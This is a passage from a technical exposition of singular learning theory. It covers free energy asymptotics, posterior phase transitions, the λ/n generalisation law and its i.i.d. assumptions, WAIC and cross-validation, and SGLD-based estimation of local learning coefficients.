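where ξ_n(w) is the sum over examples of (K(w) − f(xᵢ,w))/√K(w), divided by √n. At an optimal parameter this expression is 0/0. Take a regression y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise in which the true output is zero and the two inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1. Near the origin, f is approximately −(ax₁ + bx₂) times the noise in y, and √K is √((a² + b²)/2). Their ratio tends to a different limit along each direction of approach, so ξ_n has no value at the origin.

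A blow-up removes the difficulty. If we substitute a = u and b = uv and divide f by u, the result tends to −(x₁ + vx₂) times the noise as u goes to zero, which is a definite quantity for each slope v. Resolution of singularities therefore turns K into a product of powers, which gives the volume, and also gives the noise a definite value at every optimal point. In the 2022 review, Watanabe sets out the proof as follows.

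1. Discard the parameters for which K exceeds a small threshold. Their contribution to the integral is of order exp(−√n), which is smaller than any power of 1/n.
2. In each chart of the resolution, write K = u^(2k), short for the product of the powers u_j^(2k_j). If the variance of f is at most a constant times K, then f is divisible by u^k, so f = r(x,u) · u^k for some analytic function r. Now ξ_n(u) is the sum of u^k − r(xᵢ,u) over the examples, divided by √n, and it is well defined everywhere.
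3. The terms of this sum are independent and have mean zero. By a central limit theorem for random functions, ξ_n(u) converges in distribution to a Gaussian process ξ(u), a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The convergence is uniform in u, so the largest value of |ξ_n| stays bounded in probability.
4. Change variables to t = nu^(2k), which is nK. To leading order, the integral of φ(w) · exp(−nK_n(w)) becomes

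   (log n)^(m−1) · n^(−λ) · ∫ du* ∫ t^(λ−1) · exp(−t + √t · ξ_n(u)) dt

   with t running from 0 to infinity and a sum over charts. The measure du* lives on the optimal points where the m coordinates that determine λ and m are all zero.
5. Take minus the logarithm. The factor in front gives λ log n − (m−1) log log n. The double integral is random but has a limiting distribution, so its logarithm is O_p(1).

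The integrand in step 4, once normalised, is the distribution of t = nK under the posterior, which Watanabe calls the renormalised posterior. Without the noise term, it would be a gamma distribution with mean λ for every model. Noise raises the mean. For the line through the origin, nK averages 1, half from the width of the posterior and half from the sampling error in its centre. The heuristic's "about 1/n" is therefore only an order of magnitude, and in a model with large λ, most posterior draws have K of at least roughly λ/n.

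*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule that F_n equals the total training loss averaged over the posterior plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the prior. The averaged loss differs from nL_n(w₀) by a bounded amount, so nearly all of the λ log n term comes from the divergence, which measures how far the data have narrowed the prior. With λ = 5 and 10,000 examples, the term is about 46 in natural-log units, or 66 bits.

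### Competition between regions

The integral that defines F_n is a sum of integrals over separate regions of parameter space. Each region has its own free energy, and its posterior probability is proportional to exp(−free energy). With R regions, the total free energy lies between the smallest regional value and that value minus log R, as Watanabe shows in the 2024 review. If w_k is the best parameter inside region k and λ_k is its local learning coefficient, then up to smaller terms

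F_n ≈ the smallest value of nL(w_k) + λ_k log n

A region can hold most of the posterior without containing a globally optimal parameter. A lower λ can offset its higher loss, as long as n is not too large.

Suppose region A has loss 0.05 and λ = 5, and region B has loss 0.04 and λ = 40.

| n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 546 | 768 |
| 36,800 | 1,893 | 1,893 |
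| 100,000 | 5,058 | 4,461 |

A and B have equal posterior probability when 0.01n = 35 log n, which happens near n = 36,800. At 10,000 examples the odds in favour of A are about e^222 to 1, even though B predicts better. Up to n = 3,500 the odds move further towards A on average, because 35 log n grows faster than 0.01n. Near the crossing, the odds shift towards B by a factor of e about every 110 examples, so the posterior goes from 99% in A to 99% in B within roughly 1,000 examples, which is under 3% of the data seen so far.

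Watanabe calls such a change a phase transition. In a regular model, the posterior narrows steadily around one point, which Watanabe compares to gradually becoming more confident. In a phase transition, the posterior jumps from one part of parameter space to another that may be far away. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) classifies these jumps as first-order transitions, the physics term for abrupt changes such as melting. Watanabe adds that the jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

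The figure of 36,800 is approximate for two reasons. First, the calculation uses the expected loss L, but the posterior depends on the training loss L_n. If the difference in log loss between the best parameters of A and B has a standard deviation of 0.1 per example, the sum over 36,800 examples has a standard deviation of 19, enough to move the crossing by about 2,100 examples in either direction. Second, the calculation drops the constant terms, which include the prior density near each region. A constant of 35 in favour of A, equal to the difference in λ, would delay the crossing to about 40,600 examples, and the same constant in favour of B would reduce it to 32,900. Constants matter less as n grows. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the formula to agents trained by reward, acknowledges that they can be significant when n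 is small.

With more than two regions, some may never hold most of the posterior at any sample size. Dividing nL + λ log n by n gives L + λ · (log n)/n, so the leading region at each n minimises the loss plus a penalty on λ that shrinks as data accumulate. On a plot of loss against λ, with each region as a point, only regions on the lower convex boundary can lead. A third region with λ = 20 and loss 0.048 lies above the line joining A and B, so it never leads, even though it has a lower loss than A and a lower λ than B. With a loss of 0.043, it would lie below the line and lead from about 21,400 to 74,800 examples.

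### A test in a small network

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared such a prediction with samples from a real posterior. Their network compresses six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. It has twelve weights and six biases. Each input has a pair of weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In the solutions they studied, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

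A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, with loss 0.06874 and λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six, with loss 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The λ values differ by 3/2 because the pentagon leaves the sixth input's two weights and its bias free to vary, while the hexagon fixes all three. For the constant terms, Chen and colleagues used only the prior's contribution, half the squared length of the parameter vector, which is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon. At this scale, the constants substantially change the predicted crossing, moving it from about n = 445 to n = 601.

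For each of ten data sets at each sample size, they then drew parameters from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The hexagon became more probable than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. They caution that their method of sorting the samples into polygons became unreliable below 400 examples, and that whether a large-n formula applies at a given n must be checked empirically.

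The match is less convincing because the likelihood printed in the paper contains half the squared error, while the loss values are for the full squared error. Including the half moves the predicted crossing to about 1,320 examples, so the agreement supports the numerical prediction only if the sampled posterior used the full squared error. The direction of the change, from higher loss and lower λ to lower loss and higher λ, is the same with or without the half. These samples come from the posterior, so they do not show whether gradient descent passes through the same sequence.

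### Regions of equal loss

If two regions contain optimal parameters that define the same distribution, their training losses nL_n(w₀) are identical on every data set and cancel in the posterior odds. The odds in favour of the region with the smaller λ then depend only on volume and grow like n raised to the difference in λ. The posterior eventually concentrates entirely on that region, but slowly if the difference is small. When λ differs by 1/4, the odds grow by a factor of 10 for every 10,000-fold increase in data. When it differs by 35, doubling the data multiplies the odds by 2^35, or about 34 billion.

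If λ is the same in both regions, the odds grow as a power of log n in favour of the region with the larger multiplicity m. If m is also the same, the odds stay bounded and both regions keep a share of the posterior indefinitely. Permuting a network's hidden units produces such regions, and their shares are exactly equal if the prior treats all units alike.

*Patterning* (2026) relies on the rule for equal losses when it describes λ as determining which of several equally accurate algorithms dominates the posterior. That rule holds only if the training losses cancel. But two algorithms with the same expected loss can make different predictions on individual training examples, and their training losses then differ by a random amount that grows with n.

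### Concentration on a curve or surface

In a regular model, the posterior shrinks to a single point as data accumulate. In a singular model, the posterior probability that K exceeds any fixed positive number goes to zero, so the posterior gathers around the whole optimal set. Its distribution along that set depends on λ and m. Three functions on the square [−1, 1]² with a uniform prior illustrate the possibilities. The figures below ignore sampling noise.

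If K = a², the optimal set is the line a = 0, and every point on it has the same local learning coefficient. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around this line, but b stays uniformly distributed.

If K = w₁²w₂⁴, the optimal parameters form a cross. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the arm w₂ = 0, where the local value is 1/4, rather than on the arm w₁ = 0, where it is 1/2. The posterior stays spread along w₂ = 0, and the measure du* from the proof gives its limiting density, which is proportional to 1/√|w₁|. This density is highest near the crossing, where K is flattest, but the probability does not concentrate at a single point.

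If K = a²b², both arms have a local λ of 1/2, and the crossing has the same λ but multiplicity 2. The posterior therefore gathers at the crossing, but very slowly. The central square where |a| and |b| are both below 0.1 makes up 1% of the parameter space and holds 18% of the posterior at n = 10⁴, 55% at n = 10⁸ and 69% at n = 10¹². In the theorem's limit, the posterior concentrates at a single point, but at any practical sample size most draws lie somewhere along the arms.

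In all three cases, if all the optimal parameters define the same distribution, the predictions converge even where the parameters do not. In a regression network, any two optimal parameters then give the same output for every input, except possibly on a set of inputs that has probability zero under q(x). K does not constrain the network's outputs on that set.

### Conditions on the model and the truth

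The theorem requires a bounded, closed set of parameters with an analytic boundary, a log density ratio that is analytic in w and has enough finite moments, and independent training examples from a single distribution. It also needs a condition on the fit between model and truth. The truth is realisable if some parameter reproduces it exactly. The log density ratio has relatively finite variance if there is a constant c₀ such that, for every w,

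average of f(x,w)² ≤ c₀ · K(w)

This is what makes f divisible by u^k in step 2 of the proof, and what keeps the noise in nK_n from swamping nK.

Realisability guarantees this condition. If p(x|w₀) is the true distribution, the average of e^(−f) under it is the integral of p(x|w), which is 1. So K, the average of f, is also the average of f + e^(−f) − 1. When f is small, this expression is close to f²/2, so the average of f² is about 2K. The condition also holds if the truth is unrealisable but the model is regular at a unique best parameter. Watanabe notes in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) that the condition fails in general when the truth is both unrealisable and singular for the model.

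A one-parameter model shows how it fails. Each example is a pair of numbers with independent noise of variance 1, and the model gives them the means w and w², so its predictions lie on a parabola. Let the true means be 0 and h. K is half the squared distance from the true point (0, h) to the model's point (w, w²), minus the minimum of that quantity over w. Raising h above 0 moves the true point away from the parabola.

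| h | Best w | K near the best w | Leading correction to nL(w₀) in the average free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | w²/2 | ½ log n |
| 1/4 | 0 | w²/4 | ½ log n |
| 1/2 | 0 | w⁴/2 | −0.49 · n^(1/3) |
| 1 | ±0.71 | a separate bowl at each | −0.56 · √n |

The truth is realisable at h = 0 and unrealisable but regular at h = 1/4. At h = 1/2 the true point is the centre of curvature of the parabola's tip. Moving w then changes the distance only at fourth order but changes the predictions at first order, so the variance of f is about w² while K is w⁴/2. Noise of size √n · |w| balances nw⁴/2 when w is of order n^(−1/6), where both are of order n^(1/3). The leading correction to the free energy is therefore not ¼ log n, even though the volume law gives λ = 1/4.

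At h = 1, two points on the parabola are equally close to the truth but define different distributions. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) points out that this cannot happen under relatively finite variance. K is zero at both points, so the condition would force f to be zero there too, and the two distributions would have to be the same.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, worked out the free energy for a finite number of equally good distributions, assuming that the variance condition holds near each one separately. On average it is

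nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂−1) log log n + O(1)

The new term arises because, in any data set, one of the distributions fits better than the others by chance, and the posterior concentrates around it. For two distributions, μ is the standard deviation of the difference in their log densities, divided by √(2π). In the parabola example, μ is 0.56. At n = 10,000 the new term is −56, while ½ log n is 4.6. Nagayasu and Watanabe also mention earlier work in which a unique best distribution violates the variance condition and the correction is of order n^(1/3), as it is at h = 1/2.

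They checked the formula on a regression with a trapezoidal true function and a model of a single S-shaped curve. The true function is symmetric, so a rising curve and its falling mirror image fit equally well. They simulated between 10,000 and 60,000 data sets at each sample size n from 100 to 600. The gap between the simulated and predicted average free energy stayed roughly constant as n grew, as expected for an O(1) remainder.

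Their result limits the rule that, among regions of equal loss, the one with the smallest λ dominates. The coefficient λ̂ is an average of the regional values, weighted by the probability that each region has the lowest training loss. When regions of equal expected loss define different distributions, chance differences of order √n eventually outweigh any difference in λ log n. The leading region can also keep changing. In the parabola example with h = 1, the log odds between the two points are √2 times the sum of the first coordinates seen so far. That sum is a random walk, so it keeps changing sign, at ever longer intervals.

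Networks trained on natural data probably fall under the case the theorem does not cover in general, since nobody expects a network to reproduce the distribution of English text exactly. Applying the free energy formula to such a network therefore assumes that relatively finite variance holds, at least approximately, for the parameters with K near 1/n. This assumption is more plausible within a small region around one solution than across solutions that make different predictions.

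## From concentration to prediction error, and where i.i.d. sampling enters

### Prediction error as a difference of free energies

Write F_n = −log Z_n, where Z_n is the marginal likelihood of the first n examples. By the definition of the posterior, the Bayesian prediction gives the next example the density Z_{n+1}/Z_n. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−log p(x_{n+1} | x₁, …, x_n) = F_{n+1} − F_n

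The log loss on each new example therefore equals the increase in free energy from adding that example. For the line through the origin with the examples (1, 2), (2, 3) and (−1, −1), the free energy is 3.90 after two examples and 4.94 after three, an increase of 1.04. After two examples, the prediction at x = −1 has mean −1.33 and variance 1.17, so its log loss on the observed output of −1 is also 1.04.

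So far this is algebra, and it holds for any sequence of data. Now suppose that the next example is an independent draw from the distribution that produced the first n. Averaging over that draw turns the left side into the generalisation loss, which is G_n plus the entropy of the truth. Averaging over training sets as well gives

E[generalisation loss after n examples] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n]

On average, the free energy is nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant and a remainder that tends to zero. Going from n to n + 1 adds L(w₀) from the first term and about λ/n from the second. The third term changes by about (m−1)/(n log n), which is eventually negligible beside 1/n. If the truth is realisable, L(w₀) is its entropy, and subtracting it leaves

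E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) is a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. If the truth is unrealisable but the variance condition holds, λ/n is the average excess loss over the best parameter.

The subtraction alone is not a proof, because a remainder that tends to zero could still change by more than 1/n from one sample size to the next. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) fills this gap by showing that n times the average excess loss converges. If the limit is c, the excess losses on successive examples add up to about c log n. This sum is also the amount by which the free energy exceeds nL(w₀), which is about λ log n, so c must equal λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which relates λ to how far a model can be compressed, likewise uses λ log n to measure model complexity and λ/n to measure error.

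For the line through the origin, we can calculate the average generalisation error exactly and compare it with λ/n. If the true slope is 1 and every input is 1 or −1, the average free energy is n times the entropy plus ½ log(n + 1). The average generalisation error is therefore ½ log((n + 2)/(n + 1)). At n = 100 this is 0.00493, and λ/n is 0.005. Convergence is slower when m exceeds 1. For a model with K = a²b², n times the error is only about 0.4 at n = 10,000, although its limit is 0.5.

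The identity also explains how the posterior shifts between regions. Take the earlier regions A (loss 0.05, λ = 5) and B (loss 0.04, λ = 40). A learner confined to one region would have an expected loss of about L + λ/n, so B predicts better once n exceeds 3,500. But the full posterior stays in A until about n = 36,800, because free energy is the total loss over all the examples so far, and B's better later predictions take that long to offset its worse early ones. At the switch, the expected loss drops from 0.0501 to 0.0411. The λ in the limiting law is B's value of 40, so the law does not describe the error before the switch. In the 2022 review, Watanabe makes the general point that the model and prior with the lowest free energy do not necessarily have the lowest generalisation loss.

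### A test with a small network

In the 2010 paper, Watanabe measured the error of a network with three inputs, three tanh hidden units, three outputs and no biases, for a total of 18 weights. The true function needed only one hidden unit. Watanabe drew 100 training sets of 200 examples each and sampled the posterior for each one by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

The average generalisation error was 0.0264, with a standard error of 0.0012. A regular model with 18 parameters would have an error of about 9/200, or 0.045. Kurumadani's bound, which does not depend on the simulation, gives λ ≤ 6 for this network, so the error should be at most about 0.030. The measured error agrees with the singular theory and is far below the regular value.

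The law describes the posterior-averaged prediction. For the single parameter that best fits the training data, Watanabe's review gives an excess loss of 1/(2n) times the largest value of ξ² over the optimal set, where ξ is the sampling noise from the free energy proof. In a regular model this averages d/(2n), the same as for the posterior-averaged prediction. In a singular model the maximum is taken over a curve or surface of optimal parameters, and the best-fitting parameter predicts worse than the posterior average.

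### A limiting average compared with a guarantee

The error on one training set can be far from λ/n. As n grows, nG_n converges to a random variable whose mean is λ. For the line through the origin, that variable is half the square of a standard normal, so about 5% of training sets give an error above 1.92/n, nearly four times the average of 0.5/n. In the network experiment, the standard deviation of the error across training sets was 0.0120, almost half the mean. The theorem doesn't give the size of the o(1/n) remainder, so we can't use it to tell whether 200 examples are enough for the formula to apply.

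Probably-approximately-correct (PAC) bounds address a different question. They give an upper limit on the error that holds with a stated probability at every sample size. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, begins with M predictors whose losses lie between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every one of them satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + C · √( log(M/δ) / (2n) )

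For 1,000 predictors, C = 1, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the last term is 0.024. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities is far from its mean, then adds up the failure probabilities of the M predictors. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to infinite families by using a probability distribution over predictors and replacing log M with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution to a prior.

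These guarantees usually assume i.i.d. data, as the λ/n law does. Alquier assumes it for all the standard results. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) lists i.i.d. data among the field's usual assumptions but points out that the basic inequality behind the bounds does not need it. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) shows that some guarantees of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis type also hold unchanged for dependent data.

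The learning coefficient can appear in a finite-sample guarantee too. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, study i.i.d. data and a posterior that weights each parameter by the prior times exp(−ωn · training loss), where ω is a small positive number. They assume a condition similar to relatively finite variance, in which a constant v limits the variance of the excess loss relative to its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss averaged over this posterior is at most

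2/((1 − ωv/2) · ωn) · ( λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀ )

where C₀ does not depend on n. The cost of the guarantee is a looser number. The factor in front is smallest at ω = 1/v, where it equals 4v/n. For regression with noise of variance 1 and predictions between −1 and 1, their v is 36. With λ = 5 and 10,000 examples, the λ log n term alone then allows an excess squared error of 0.66. The limiting law for the ordinary posterior gives a squared error of 0.001. C₀ can be large as well. In their example of reconstructing a matrix as a product of two thinner ones, their estimate of the constant grows with the square of the inner dimension, while λ grows at most linearly.

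### Estimating the error from training data

G_n depends on the unknown true distribution, so nobody can compute it directly. The training loss T_n, which is the average log loss of the Bayesian prediction on the training examples, is too optimistic because the posterior has already used those examples. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one example, predicts it from the others, and averages the resulting losses over all n choices. This does not require n separate posteriors. Dividing by p(xᵢ|w) cancels example i's factor in the likelihood, which leads to the formula

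C_n = (1/n) · Σᵢ log( posterior average of 1/p(xᵢ|w) )

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Watanabe introduced, instead adds a correction to the training loss:

W_n = T_n + (1/n) · Σᵢ ( posterior variance of log p(xᵢ|w) )

The sum of these variances is the functional variance, V_n. It is large when parameters that are still plausible assign very different probabilities to the training examples. For the line with three examples, the training loss is 1.14, WAIC is 1.27 and the cross-validation loss is 1.30. Neither WAIC nor the cross-validation loss requires λ or a parameter count.

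*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) defines the singular fluctuation ν as half the limiting average of V_n. The paper assumes i.i.d. examples and essentially the same conditions as the free energy theorem. The table gives the leading term of each average, together with Watanabe's measurements on the network. The generalisation loss is relative to L(w₀), and the other three quantities are relative to L_n(w₀), the training loss of an optimal parameter.

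| Quantity | Average excess | Value for λ = 5.6, ν = 7.9, n = 200 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation loss | λ/n | 0.028 | 0.0264 |
| Training loss | (λ − 2ν)/n | −0.051 | −0.0511 |
| Cross-validation | λ/n | 0.028 | 0.0298 |
| WAIC | λ/n | 0.028 | 0.0278 |

Watanabe estimated λ and ν numerically, and both values match what the measured averages imply, so the close agreement in the table is only a consistency check. WAIC and cross-validation provide better evidence because they came close to the true error without using λ or ν.

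The gap between generalisation loss and training loss is 2ν/n. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν and λ both equal d/2, so the gap is d/n, the correction used in Akaike's information criterion. For this network, d/n is 0.09, while the measured gap was 0.0775.

The deviance information criterion, another common method, fails badly here because it uses the loss at the average parameter. In a singular model, the average of parameters that fit well can fit poorly. For the one-unit network with true function tanh(x), the average of the two posterior peaks is the origin, where the output is always zero. In Watanabe's experiment, this criterion gave an average excess loss of −35.1.

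WAIC has its own bias in small samples. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) compares the series expansions of WAIC and cross-validation. The first three terms of WAIC match those of cross-validation, but the later ones match those of the training loss. If the later terms are not negligible, WAIC is biased towards the training loss and is too optimistic.

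Both estimates are also less informative about a single training set than about the average. Let A be the posterior average of √(nK) · ξ_n, which measures how strongly the posterior follows the sampling noise. For large n,

n · (excess generalisation loss) ≈ λ + ½(A − V_n)

n · (excess cross-validation loss) ≈ λ − ½(A − V_n)

The random parts have opposite signs, so the two excess losses always add up to about 2λ/n. When cross-validation gives a low value, the true error tends to be high. In the network experiment, the correlation between them was −0.854.

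In practice, L_n(w₀) is unknown and adds its own noise. For this network at n = 200, its standard deviation is about 0.087, roughly three times λ/n. Comparing two models on the same data cancels this noise if they have the same best distribution.

### Where the proof uses i.i.d. sampling

Like the volume law, the formula for F_{n+1} − F_n does not depend on how the data are generated, and a learner can compute F_n even when the examples are dependent. The argument uses the i.i.d. assumption at four later points, where independence and identical distribution serve different purposes.

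Two changes to the line example each break one part of the i.i.d. assumption. In the first, someone records every example twice, so each example still follows the training distribution, but the copies are dependent. In the second, the examples are independent, but the true slope is 1 for the first 1,000 and 2 afterwards. Inputs are again 1 or −1.

**The average loss must converge to one fixed K.** Identical distribution gives every term in K_n(w) the same mean, K(w). When the slope changes, the terms no longer share a mean. After 2,000 examples, the average loss is lowest at a slope of 1.5, which is wrong for both halves of the data, and this minimum keeps moving as more examples arrive. Independence makes the variance of the average shrink like 1/n, so the average converges. It can still converge under some dependence. With duplicated examples, for instance, it converges with twice the variance.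 But if all n examples were copies of a single draw, it would never converge to K.

**The fluctuation term must have a Gaussian limit with the right covariance.** Identical distribution ensures that every term in ξ_n has mean zero. Independence justifies the central limit theorem in the proof and makes the covariance of the sum, after division by n, equal to that of a single example. The λ/n law depends on this covariance, which Watanabe uses in an integration by parts over the Gaussian noise to show that A and V_n have the same limiting average. These averages cancel in the formula for the generalisation loss, leaving λ.

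Duplicated examples break this cancellation. The posterior narrows as if all n examples were new, but its centre has the sampling error of n/2 examples. The average of A doubles from 1 to 2 while V_n stays near 1, so the average error on a new draw is 1/n instead of the 0.5/n given by the λ/n law. The free energy still grows like nL_n(w₀) + ½ log n, so its λ log n term is unchanged.

**The next example must follow the same distribution as the first n.** The difference F_{n+1} − F_n is the loss on the next example in the sequence. Identical distribution means that this example follows the training distribution, and independence means that knowing the first n examples doesn't change that. When every second example duplicates the one before it, the average excess loss is about 1/n on a new example and zero on its copy. The mean of these two values is λ/n, which agrees with the free energy, but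 neither value is itself λ/n. When the slope changes, the excess loss on example 1,001 is about 0.5, compared with a λ/n of 0.0005. For the same reason, this identity does not give the error on test data from another distribution.

**Cross-validation requires the left-out example to act like a new one.** For i.i.d. data, the average cross-validation loss with n examples exactly equals the average generalisation loss with n − 1, for every n. Independence ensures that the remaining examples contain no information about the one left out. Identical distribution makes that example a typical test case and the others a typical training set. If the data contain duplicates, the left-out example's copy stays in the training set, and the average excess cross-validation loss is close to zero, although the true value is 1/n. WAIC fails in the same way.

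WAIC and cross-validation differ when an experimenter fixes the inputs in advance and only the outputs are random. The relevant error is then the one on new outputs at the same inputs. In the review, Watanabe notes that WAIC still estimates this error if the outputs are independent given the inputs. Cross-validation does not, because removing an example also removes its input. Suppose that 99 inputs equal 0.1 and one equals 10. If the true slope is drawn from the prior, the average excess loss on a new output at x = 10 is 0.34. WAIC's contribution from that input averages 0.35, but cross-validation's averages 1.97, because the other 99 examples provide little information about the slope. For time series and other general forms of dependence, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) describes the evaluation methods as not yet fully developed.

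With grouped data, such as pupils within schools, the analyst must choose what counts as one example. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (2018) distinguishes two versions of WAIC. The conditional version keeps a separate parameter for each group and estimates the loss for new members of the existing groups. The marginal version averages over those parameters, treats each group as a single example, and estimates the loss for a new group. The two versions can therefore give different values on the same data.

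### Why the estimates apply only to the training distribution

T_n, C_n and W_n are all averages over the training examples, so as n grows they converge to averages under the distribution that produced those examples. They give no information about inputs that this distribution never generates. For example, a regression y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1 might be trained only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ are equal, both 1 or both −1. The data then determine w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ − w₂, which keeps its prior distribution no matter how many examples there are. The model has λ = 1/2, so with 10,000 examples the average generalisation error is about 0.00005, and WAIC and cross-validation estimate it correctly on average.

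At a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output depends only on w₁ − w₂. If the true weights are (1, 0) and the prior on each weight is a standard normal, the Bayesian prediction has mean 0 and variance 3, while the true output has mean 1 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence at this input is 0.38. More training data of the same kind would not reduce it, and neither WAIC nor cross-validation would reveal it.

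## Whether trained networks follow the Bayesian account

The free energy and error formulas describe a posterior, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, returns a single parameter w*. SGD starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step downhill on the loss of a small random batch of examples, without explicitly using a prior or volume.

Gradient descent can end at parameters far from where the posterior concentrates. If K = a²b², the posterior slowly concentrates at the origin. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts at a = 1, b = 0.5 ends at a = 0.87, b = 0. Only runs that start with |a| = |b| reach the origin.

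Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for low λ has been proved only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it also holds for SGD. To investigate, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient at the parameters that training reaches and track how the estimate changes.

### An estimator based on nearby parameters

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced draws parameters near w* and measures how far their loss exceeds the loss at w*. The draws come from a softened posterior, whose density is proportional to

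exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w*|² )

The inverse temperature β weakens the influence of the data, and the second term pulls the draws towards w* with strength γ. With β = 1/log n, the estimate is

λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( average of L_n(w) over the draws − L_n(w*) )

This works for the same reason as the free energy formula. Without sampling noise, the average of nK is λ under the ordinary posterior, and the average of nβK is λ under the softened one. The softening also shrinks the effect of sampling noise. For the line through the origin with a nearly flat prior, we can measure the loss relative to that of the true slope. The average estimate at β = 1 is then 0, because the best-fitting slope's training loss is lower than the true slope's by, on average, as much as the posterior's spread adds. At β = 1/log n with 10,000 examples, the average estimate is 0.45, close to λ = 1/2.

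Watanabe had already proposed using the average of nL_n at this temperature to estimate the free energy, and named it the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). It has the same leading terms as F_n, nL_n(w₀) + λ log n, and requires samples at only one temperature. Lau and colleagues made it local by adding the pull towards w*.

Estimates of λ from WBIC converge slowly. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) gives their random error as order 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces it by only about 30%. The paper compares three estimators on small statistical models. Watanabe's uses the difference between WBIC at two temperatures, Imai's uses the variance of the total log loss, and Takio and Suzuki's subtracts the training loss of the Bayesian prediction from WBIC. Takio and Suzuki's had the lowest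 bias and variance, but the proven rate is the same for all three. The estimates can also have a systematic error. For K = a²b² on the square, with no noise and perfect sampling, the WBIC-based estimate is 0.39 at 10,000 examples and 0.42 at a million, while λ is 0.5.

The choice of γ affects which directions count. In a bowl-shaped loss, a direction with curvature μ adds

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use an equivalent formula and note that the total is half of an older measure, David MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters. A direction contributes nearly 1/2 if nβμ is much larger than γ, and almost nothing if it is much smaller. With a million examples and γ = 1, the dividing line is a curvature of about 0.000014. The estimate therefore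 treats a nearly flat direction as flat, which the limiting λ does not.

### Langevin sampling and its failures

Drawing from this density in millions of dimensions requires a cheap sampler. Most studies use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent:

1. Start at w*.
2. Pick a small batch of training examples and compute the gradient g of their average log loss.
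3. Move w by −(ε/2) · (nβg + γ(w − w*)), where ε is the step size.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance ε to every weight.
5. Record the batch loss and return to step 2.

After enough steps, the parameters the chain visits should approximate draws from the density. The user discards the early part of the chain, averages the losses over the rest, subtracts L_n(w*) and multiplies by nβ. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

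Lau and colleagues regard the step size ε as the most important setting. In a bowl-shaped direction, let h = nβμ + γ. With exact gradients, the chain's variance is 1/(h(1 − εh/4)) instead of the correct 1/h. The variance is a third too large at εh = 1, and the chain diverges at εh = 4. If the step is too small, the variance is too low because the chain doesn't have time to spread out. For their largest networks, Lau and colleagues used 50,000 steps with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸. A direction with h = 100 then reaches only about a tenth of its correct variance, so the estimate misses most of that direction's contribution.

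They recommend checking that the loss along the chain rises and then levels off completely, since even a slow upward slope can indicate a serious underestimate. The acceptance probability, which an exact version of the sampler would use to reject bad steps, should average between 0.9 and 0.95. A negative estimate means that the chain has found lower loss than at w*. A stronger pull toward w* can prevent this, but if γ is too large, the pull overwhelms the data and the estimate no longer depends on the local geometry. They suggest values of γ between 1 and 10.

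No general theorem guarantees that the sampler works on such models. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, and that deep linear networks violate this limit. For example, if the target density in one dimension is proportional to exp(−w⁴), the gradient step moves w to w − 2εw³. Once |w| exceeds 1/√ε, this step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started, and the next step overshoots by more. Chains that begin at a minimum seldom get that far, which may be why local sampling works in practice, but Hitchcock and Hoogland describe its success as an open theoretical problem.

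### Checks against known values

Aoyagi's formula gives the exact λ of deep linear networks, so estimates of λ can be checked against it. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices. Across 545 runs, the estimates closely matched the theoretical values at every scale. They were still accurate when SGD had to find the minimum first.

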